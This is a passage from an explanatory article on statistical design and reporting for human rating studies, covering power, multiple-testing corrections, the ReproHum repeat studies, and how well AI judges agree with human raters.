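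Norman mainly asks whether the p-value for a difference in averages is trustworthy, and it usually is. Liddell and Kruschke ask instead whether a difference in average answers reflects a difference in opinion, which is less certain near the ends of the scale. The ordinal model also assumes that opinions follow a bell curve beyond the last category, which nobody can check directly. In the example, about 15% of raters give $B$ a 1 or a 2, so a team might sensibly prefer $A$ whatever the model's estimate. The choice of model hardly matters for a lead as large as 2.37 points, but researchers should fit both models and publish the full distribution of answers when the lead is 0.2 points and both systems score near the top.

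### More raters or more cases?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. The table uses the invented variances from before and assumes a true gap of 0.5 points.

| Design | Pairs judged in total | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 raters, the same 20 cases each | 660 | 0.21 | 66% |
| 66 raters, the same 20 cases each | 1,320 | 0.17 | 80% |
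| 33 raters, the same 40 cases each | 1,320 | 0.18 | 80% |
| 33 raters in three groups, with 20 different cases per group | 660 | 0.17 | 80% |
| Unlimited raters, the same 20 cases | Unlimited | 0.13 | 94% |
| Unlimited raters, the same 5 cases | Unlimited | 0.27 | 30% |

The fourth design gives as much statistical power as doubling the number of raters or the number of cases per rater, without extra work for the raters. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when each answer is a burden on participants. They warn that finding enough material can be difficult, but a generative system can easily make more outputs. *Wakey-Wakey* drew its 20 GIFs from a set of 77, so 60 were available.

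The last row shows why a huge online sample can't compensate for having only five cases. Judd and colleagues report that this surprises many researchers, who expect enough participants to make up for any shortcoming. In lie detection research, one field they mention, studies had an average of 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

As a rule of thumb, Judd and colleagues advise increasing whichever sample is smaller, if raters and cases vary about equally. A study with 300 raters and ten cases benefits far more from ten more cases than from ten more raters. Researchers can also raise power by choosing similar cases, such as GIFs of a single cartoon puppy, but the result then applies only to cases of that kind.

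To calculate power in advance, researchers need estimates of the variances, which they can get from a pilot or from earlier studies that published their raw ratings. They should base the calculation on the smallest gap they would care about. Using the gap from a small pilot is risky because teams tend to go ahead with a full study when the pilot's gap was large by chance.

### Reporting the size of a difference

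A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so readers also need the difference and an interval around it. *Iconix* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both. The system it describes turns a word into a grid of matching icons, from detailed to simple. Thirty-two people made icons with it and with ChatGPT, then rated their experience and the results. On a usability score out of 100, the new system averaged 79.5 and ChatGPT 63.6, with a $t$ of 5.76. Dividing the 15.9-point difference by 5.76 gives a standard error of 2.8, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 22 points.

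Sun and colleagues also report Cohen's $d$, the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, which is 1.02 here. It helps readers compare questions with different scales, but its value depends on how much averaging comes first. In the invented example, the same gap of 0.5 gives a $d$ of 0.24 when divided by the standard deviation of single gaps, and 0.56 when divided by the standard deviation of the raters' average gaps over 20 cases. The gap in points is easier to interpret, and a report that also gives $d$ should state which standard deviation it used.

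In *Iconix*, people judged icons they had made themselves, which is unusual for a rating study. Each person worked on only two ideas, "hamburger" with one system and "hope" with the other. The tests treat the 32 people as the sample, which is appropriate for judging whether other people would prefer the system on these two ideas. They can't show whether the preference would extend to other ideas, such as "justice" or "bicycle".

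### Correcting for many questions

Sun and colleagues tested 20 differences. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Researchers who run many tests therefore need a stricter significance threshold for each one.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method also controls the risk of getting at least one false positive, but it is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Any adjusted value lower than the one before it is raised to match.

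| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.060 |

All four original values are below 0.05. One survives Bonferroni and two survive Holm.

Sun and colleagues applied Holm's method separately to the six questions on workload, the six on creativity and the seven on the finished designs, and did not correct the single usability test. Seventeen of the 19 corrected results remained significant. They seem to have skipped the last step of the method, since their table gives an adjusted p-value of 0.222 for one creativity question and 0.124 for another whose original p-value was larger. The second should also be 0.222. Similar slips elsewhere in the table don't change any conclusion.

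For each question, they also tested whether the data looked normal, then used a paired t-test if it did and a Wilcoxon test if it didn't, so neighbouring rows of the same table use different tests. With 32 people the two tests usually agree, so it would have been simpler to choose one in advance and use the other as a check.

Researchers should decide how to group the questions before they see the data, because smaller groups need milder corrections. Better still, they can name one main question in advance, such as which system's clips people find more pleasing, and treat the others as supporting detail. Wang and colleagues corrected across three ratings in their virtual-reality design task, and all three differences remained significant. The correction addresses false alarms from testing several ratings, but not the small number of cases, since each person judged only four pairs of panoramas.

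### No significant difference is not equality

*Iconix* marks the two hypotheses without a significant result as "Rejected" in its results table. One was that the system would help people express themselves more creatively. On a seven-point question, the new system did better by 0.53 points ($t$ = 1.64), with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 1.19. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit and with a benefit of more than one point, so "undecided" would be a better label.

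Small studies make it easy to mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference, because modest differences rarely reach significance in them. Wang and colleagues came close to this mistake when they compared viewing the same panoramas in a headset and on a desktop screen. People named the intended emotion 32.7% of the time in the headset and 27.2% on the screen. Wang and colleagues sensibly declined to claim an improvement, but they called the two results comparable. Even if all 416 answers for each display were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 12 percentage points, and 12 points would be a large gain on 27%.

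A team that wants to show that two systems are equally good needs an equivalence test. The team first decides what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.3 points. It then calculates a 90% interval for the difference, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error at each end. If the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the team can claim equivalence.

Showing equivalence takes more data than many teams expect. With 33 raters, 20 shared cases and the invented variances, the 90% interval extends 0.35 points on either side of the observed gap. Even if the two systems' averages were identical, the interval would extend beyond 0.3 in both directions, so the study could never show equivalence. The design with three groups of cases would reduce the 0.35 to 0.29, which is enough only if the observed gap is almost exactly zero.

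## What happens when people or AI judges repeat a rating study

A significance test estimates what other raters would say about other cases, and repeating the study checks this directly. Between 2023 and 2025, labs in the ReproHum project repeated 26 experiments in which people had judged language systems, such as programs that summarise or paraphrase text. Some results barely changed, but in one experiment the system rated best in the original study was rated worst in the repeat.

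### Agreement, repetition and validity

In 2021, Hosking and Lapata built a system that paraphrases questions. Their raters saw a question with two paraphrases, each from a different system, and picked the one closer in meaning. In *ReproHum*, Arvan and Parde (2025) describe repeating that test with new raters, who agreed with one another only moderately (0.539, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The four systems still ranked in the same order, because each system's score came from 1,800 choices, enough for individual disagreements to average out.

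Close agreement among raters does not guarantee that a result will repeat. Three raters may agree because they happen to share a taste, and three others with a different shared taste may agree on a different result. Even a result that repeats with close agreement may be invalid, because the new raters may make the same mistake as the first, such as favoring longer rewrites.

A repeat that succeeds under changed conditions is stronger evidence than one that copies everything. In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) takes two terms from the science of measurement: repeatability, which is how close results are when everything stays the same, including the people who measure, and reproducibility, which is how close they are when some conditions change. A report should list the conditions that changed. Arvan and Parde recruited on Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk, admitted Australians and Canadians,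 raised the pay from about $10.50 to $15 an hour, and asked only one of the three original questions.

### Measuring how far a score moved

ReproHum's main measure is CV\*, a coefficient of variation corrected for very small samples. It expresses the spread of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their mean, so lower values mean closer results:

$$\mathrm{CV}^* = 100 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}.$$

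Here $n$ is the number of studies, usually two or three, $m$ is the mean of their scores, and $s^*$ is the standard deviation, adjusted because small samples tend to understate it. With two studies, the formula gives almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their mean.

Before calculating CV\*, researchers shift the rating scale to start at zero. In one experiment, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. One system averaged 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. After subtracting 1 from each, the difference is 0.86 and the mean is 3.28, so CV\* is about 26. Without the shift, CV\* would be 20, and the same ratings would seem less repeatable if the scale were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

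*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), the final report on the project's shared tasks, treats CV\* values up to about 10 as good, from 10 to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. It also counts how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order. The readability experiment shows why both measures are needed. All three systems' scores fell by 0.57 to 0.94 points, for an average CV\* of 25.85, but their order didn't change. The new raters were probably just stricter.

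Even after the shift to zero, CV\* has the weakness that its value depends on which end of the scale counts as good. In another experiment, raters ranked two summarising systems first or second. The average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 originally, and 1.27 and 1.33 in one repeat, which gives a poor average CV\* of 43.5. If first place had scored 1 and second place 0, the same votes would have given 29.9, just inside the medium band.

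### What the repeats found

The labs used the original outputs and as much of the original material as the authors could supply. In the first round, the organisers tried to settle every unclear detail of the original design. They later stopped because this was infeasible and because they reasoned that a sound result should hold despite minor differences. Where details were missing, they had the labs agree on a solution.

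Belz and colleagues report an average CV\* of 16.35 for comparative judgements, in which raters choose between outputs or rank them, and 23.06 for absolute ratings. The published values for the individual experiments make the advantage of comparative judgements look fragile.

| Type of judgement | Experiments | Mean CV\* | Median CV\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 11 | 16.35 | 20.48 |
| Absolute | 10 | 23.06 | 18.16 |

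By the median, absolute ratings did slightly better. Their mean is higher because of two experiments with values above 55, one with two raters and the other with four. Without those two, the mean for absolute ratings would be 14.55. The difference between the two means, 6.7, is also smaller than its own standard error of about 7.2. (The other five experiments asked raters to count things or attach yes/no labels.)

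Comparative scores also have a built-in advantage on this measure. Every win for one system is a loss for another, so stricter raters can't lower all the scores at once, as they did in the readability experiment. This helps researchers who care only about which system is better, but it doesn't mean that people judge more consistently when they compare.

Repeatability is more clearly related to the number of raters. Of the 14 experiments that originally had at least seven raters or used large online panels, 13 had a CV\* below 23, compared with only four of the other 12. Three of those four came from a single study with three raters, so a small panel can give repeatable results.

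Results also tended to be closer when raters had fewer response options. Seven of the 17 experiments with at most three possible answers had a CV\* below 11, compared with two of the nine that offered more. One of those two used a seven-point scale with 60 raters and had a CV\* of 3.44, among the lowest in the project.

The two worst CV\* values came from asking raters to count facts in a summary. CV\* was 11.88 for facts that the data supported and 84.78 for facts that the data contradicted. Contradictions are probably rarer, and a small change in a count near zero is a large percentage change.

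These patterns come from a few dozen experiments that also differed in their questions, systems and raters. Nobody assigned the studies to use seven-point scales or two options, so those other differences may explain some of the patterns. The experiments were all about language, including one on synthetic speech, and people may judge animations or melodies more or less consistently than they judge summaries.

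### Two studies of preserved meaning

Hosking and Lapata's comparison of rewritten questions was one of the project's clearest successes. Two labs repeated it, each with 120 raters. Scores range from −100 for a system that loses every comparison to 100 for one that wins every comparison.

| System | Original | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1.44 |
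| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13.44 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

All six pairs of systems kept their order in both repeats, and the average CV\* was 4.11.

A 2022 study by Reif and colleagues tested whether sentences kept their meaning when language models rewrote them in a new style. Six raters scored each output on a slider from 0 to 100. The paper showed its results only as a bar chart, so the lab that repeated the study had to recover the scores by counting pixels.

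| System | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90.29 | 45.81 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.76 | 73.32 |
| Augmented zero-shot | 86.47 | 65.10 |
| Dual RL | 85.29 | 68.24 |
| Human | 85.29 | 74.81 |
| Zero-shot | 69.71 | 49.44 |

Only six of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order, fewer than expected from a random shuffle. Five of the other nine changed because the top system fell to the bottom.

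The first study, which compared outputs, had 20 times as many raters in each repeat as the slider study. Its systems were also further apart, with 97 points between best and worst. Because of these differences, the two studies are weak grounds for choosing comparisons over sliders. In the slider study, five of the six systems originally scored within five points of one another, and two tied exactly, so any repeat was likely to reorder them. Those small gaps don't explain why one system fell 44 points. The six raters in the repeat may have understood "meaning" differently from the original six, or there may be a mistake in either the original study or the repeat.

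### What papers leave out

Most rating studies can't be repeated from the paper alone. Arvan and Parde cite an earlier ReproHum survey of 177 papers, only about 13% of which had enough accessible information for someone to repeat the study with confidence.

Two analyses from June 2026 show which details papers leave out. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating longer texts for 20 details, such as the number of raters and their instructions. Even brief mentions counted, and the median paper had seven of the 20. Nearly all named the quality they asked about (98%), and most gave the number of outputs (85%) and of raters (77%). Only about half included the instructions, 29% mentioned pay, and 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals. None had used a power calculation to choose the sample size. Among papers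 that gave the number of raters, the most common number was three.

For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model matched the agreed human answers about as well as two people matched each other. Papers usually reported how raters were recruited (90.4%) and what expertise they had (86.5%), but seldom whether they were trained (18.7%) or how well they knew the language (24.0%). About a third (34.1%) released their guidelines.

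The two analyses seem to disagree about recruitment, since Mei and colleagues found that 65% of papers omitted the recruitment platform. A phrase such as "graduate students" probably counts as information about recruitment but not about the platform. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, so their percentages may be higher than those for the field as a whole. Research teams may also have followed practices they didn't report, such as training their raters.

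Studies that used people to evaluate a model left out more details than studies that used people to build a dataset. People who build a dataset expect others to inspect it, whereas a rating study is often one table near the end of a paper about something else. Checklists have not obviously helped, since reporting at these conferences was already improving before they introduced one in 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards.

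### A datasheet for a rating study

Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, offer a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which researchers can attach to a paper. It has five parts:

1. **Sources.** Where to find the paper, the materials and the person responsible.
2. **Systems.** What they take in, what they produce and what task they perform.
3. **Outputs, raters and design.** How many outputs there were and whether the team drew them at random or by hand, how it recruited, paid and trained the raters, whether any of them were friends or authors, what they saw on the screen, and which answers the team excluded.
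4. **Qualities.** For each one, its name and definition, the exact question, the possible answers, and how well raters agreed with each other and with themselves.
5. **Ethics.**

The form was designed for language research, although its options include speech, images and video. A team testing animated words would want to add the typeface, clip length and display size.

Belz and Thomson recommend filling in the form before the study starts and registering it publicly, so that the design is fixed before anyone sees the results. This can also expose mistakes while there is time to correct them. The *Wakey-Wakey* researchers would have had to write "perceived emotion" as the quality and, a few lines away, "your emotion toward the displayed GIF" as the question, and they might have noticed that the two didn't match.

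### Checking an AI judge against people

Careful human studies are expensive, and researchers increasingly use AI judges instead. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand used AI judges, and a fifth of those used them to rate some qualities that no person had rated. In the wider set of papers on longer texts, the share with any human evaluation at one large conference fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

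An AI judge is a general-purpose model that receives the outputs with instructions much like a rater's and returns a score or a choice. A learned score comes from a network trained on people's earlier ratings or preferences. For example, the LAION Aesthetic Predictor gives any picture a single score for attractiveness. If either method reliably matched human judgement, these fields could use it as the metric they lack.

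Researchers check an AI judge by having it and people assess the same outputs, then measuring how well they agree. They can do this for individual outputs or for whole systems, which is much easier. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that translate the text inside images, two AI judges each ranked four systems in the same order as people did. A judge that guessed would do this once in 24 attempts. All eight of the judges' average scores were higher than the human ones, by a little under two points on average. The judges could therefore replace people for ranking these systems, but not for deciding whether one had reached a fixed standard.

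Agreement between people is a realistic target for AI judges. For *ValueGround* (2026), four people and a pair of AI models scored 36 examples on the same questions. The models' total scores correlated with the human average at 0.633. When the researchers compared each person with the average of the other three, the correlation was 0.581. This comparison slightly favors the models, because an average of four people is less noisy than an average of three. By the usual formulas, a fifth person's scores would have correlated with the four-person average at about 0.60. With only 36 examples, the models' true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.80. Their agreement with people also varied by question, and on one of the four their correlation was only 0.345, compared with 0.520 for people.

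### Aesthetics

The evidence is best for aesthetics and general visual quality. In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each image from 14 generators on aesthetic quality, visual flaws and two other criteria. At best, Gemini and the human raters put images in the same order 79% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another or slightly more. Gemini was much less useful for identifying which part of an image had gone wrong.

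Other results are weaker. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's scores for visual quality had a correlation of 0.57 with people's, compared with 0.50 for the newer version of the LAION predictor and 0.42 for the older one. GPT-5's scores correlated more strongly with the newer predictor's (0.68) than with people's. *VIF-Bench* counts this as support for GPT-5's scores, but it could equally mean that GPT-5 and the predictor share biases that people don't have.

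*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) reports rank correlations that vary by model, from 0.54 to 0.86 for overall preference and from 0.14 to 0.86 for image contrast. The published p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only seven images, so the differences between models may be mostly due to chance.

*Lost in Read-out* (2026) compared five models' quality scores for photographs with human opinion and found that the models gave too much weight to vivid colour and too little to sharpness. In one of the two photograph collections, people's ratings correlated strongly with sharpness (0.60) but hardly at all with colourfulness (−0.02). A team could therefore raise its scores from such a judge by increasing the saturation of its images.

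People may also want a picture to convey meaning as well as look good. In *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026), experts judged how well generated artworks conveyed their intended meaning. Standard scores for image quality, fit to the prompt and human preference correlated weakly or hardly at all with the experts' judgements. AI judges given a structured way to interpret the work did better.

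### Likeness

Agreement on likeness depends on how closely an output can copy its reference. Animated web pages can reproduce a video exactly, and the automatic scores for them in *AnimWeb-Bench* correlated with people's preferences at about 0.7.

Likeness of meaning is harder to judge, and how well AI judges agree with people depends on which people do the rating. Belz and colleagues gave the slider task from Reif and colleagues' study to a set of AI judges. Across the six systems, the judges' scores correlated at 0.70 with the original raters' scores and at 0.33 with the new raters' scores. A team that checked the judges only against the original raters would have been fairly satisfied with them, but would have looked for better ones if it had used the new raters instead.

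Neither result shows whether a judge could tell that an animated word moves like a puppy, which would need its own check.

### Emotion

An automatic judge that agrees with people about beauty can't be assumed to agree with them about emotion. In *EmoScene*, the new image generator won every pair of angry pictures in the human comparison, but an automatic classifier recognised anger slightly more often in the older generator's pictures. The tasks differed, because the raters also considered whether the scene was plausible, but a team that relied on the classifier would have picked the older generator.

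In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three AI judges compared 60 pairs of generated images. For each pair, they chose the image with stronger evidence of a cultural value or said that the two were about the same. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was 0.30 among people and 0.55 among the AI judges. But agreement with the human majority was only 0.30 for the best AI judge and 0.12 to 0.14 for the other two.

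Most of the disagreement between the human and AI judges came from ties. The human majority rated the two images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while the AI majority did so in only five. In the 30 pairs where the human majority chose an image, the AI majority chose the same one 22 times. An AI judge like this could rank one of two equally expressive systems above the other, particularly if something irrelevant such as colour decided the close calls.

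Replacing people with AI judges is also difficult when the question is about felt emotion. A person who says a melody moved them is describing a reaction, but a model's answer is a prediction of how people react, which can only be checked against people's reports.

### Should AI judges replace raters?

AI judges are cheap enough to score every output a system makes, which removes the temptation to hand-pick a few. Boredom doesn't affect their scores after 40 clips. They could also make scores comparable across studies, because two teams could run exactly the same judge, whereas a 4.7 from one group of human raters is not comparable with a 4.7 from another. Stronger models have already overtaken GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so tests of those two may understate what judges can do now.

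A judge that is as good as one person is still not as good as a panel. If the four people in *ValueGround* are typical, the average ratings from two separate groups of 30 people would correlate at about 0.96, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. Asking one model 30 times removes only its random variation. If it gives saturated colours higher ratings, it will do so all 30 times. Adding other models helps less than adding people if the models share biases, as the judges of cultural values seem to have done. Speech judges that give louder recordings higher ratings have the same kind of fault.

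Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, point out that AI judges sometimes match people very well and sometimes don't, for reasons nobody fully understands. Researchers therefore have to check a judge against human ratings for each new model, task and subject, which brings back the human rating work they hoped to avoid. Those ratings must also be good, because three hurried raters can make a poor judge look accurate or a good one look poor.

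The case for replacing human raters with an AI judge is strongest during development, when a team needs to know by tomorrow which of 20 versions is most promising and can tolerate some mistakes. It is weakest for a published claim that people find something beautiful or sad. A team that relies on an AI judge should report it as carefully as it would report human raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest recording the exact model and version, the prompt and decision rules, the sampling settings, and how the team validated the judge. Without the version, nobody can rerun the study after the provider updates or withdraws the model.

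### Using AI judges when human studies conflict

Huidrom and Belz propose a use of AI judges that needs no separate validation. When one repeat of a study confirms it and another contradicts it, several AI judges can do the same task. If all the judges agree strongly with one side and disagree strongly with the other, the side they agree with is more likely to be right.

Researchers used language models to re-examine three cases from ReproHum, covering five experiments, in which one repeat of a rating study confirmed the original and another contradicted it. They gave groups of models the instructions written for people, with as many models in each group as there had been human raters. The ratings from all 12 groups agreed with the original study and the repeat that confirmed it, although the pattern was less clear for grammar than for the other qualities.

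The kind of disagreement can suggest what went wrong. In one conflict, people had scored meeting summaries for how informative they were, and the dissenting repeat's scores had almost no correlation with any others, as if someone had accidentally shuffled them. In another, the dissenting repeat ranked the original study's worst system best on all three qualities. On two of them, its scores correlated negatively with everyone else's, which could happen if a bug reversed the signs. Huidrom and Belz offer these as possibilities, and an unusual sample of raters might also explain some of the conflicts.

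The unanimous agreement among the 12 groups is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because nine of them were different combinations of the same six models. Those nine judged the meeting summaries, which included one written by a person for each meeting. In the original study, the human summaries scored 4.70 out of 5 and no system scored above 3.52. One group's scores correlated with the original scores at 0.89, but at only 0.38 without the human summaries. The judges mostly confirmed that people wrote better summaries than 2021 software did. This casts doubt on the repeat study that disagreed with the original, which gave the human summaries 2.40, but it is little evidence of how the systems rank against each other.

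Belz and colleagues applied the method to three more conflicts in 2025. In the first, two raters had checked scientific definitions from three systems for errors. In the original study, both raters agreed on an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions. The figures were 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat, and 25%, 35% and 85% with AI judges. The AI judges' results clearly support the original finding of large differences between the systems.

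The second conflict was over how the two summarising systems ranked. The AI judges agreed with the original study and the first repeat, but not with the second repeat, and Belz and colleagues consider the question settled. But the two systems' average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35 from the AI judges, and 1.49 and 1.46 in the second repeat. Both gaps are too small to support much of a conclusion, and the systems may be about equally good.

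The check on the third study, Reif and colleagues' slider study, was inconclusive. The AI judges matched 10 of the original's 15 orderings and nine of the repeat's. Their scores correlated more strongly with the original's but were closer in value to the repeat's, with a CV\* of 16 for the repeat and 34 for the original. They ranked the disputed Paraphrase system second and gave it 65.75, almost midway between the 90.29 and 45.81 from the human studies. Belz and colleagues suggest that neither human study may reflect the true picture, which more raters might reveal. A second human repeat was still under way when they wrote.
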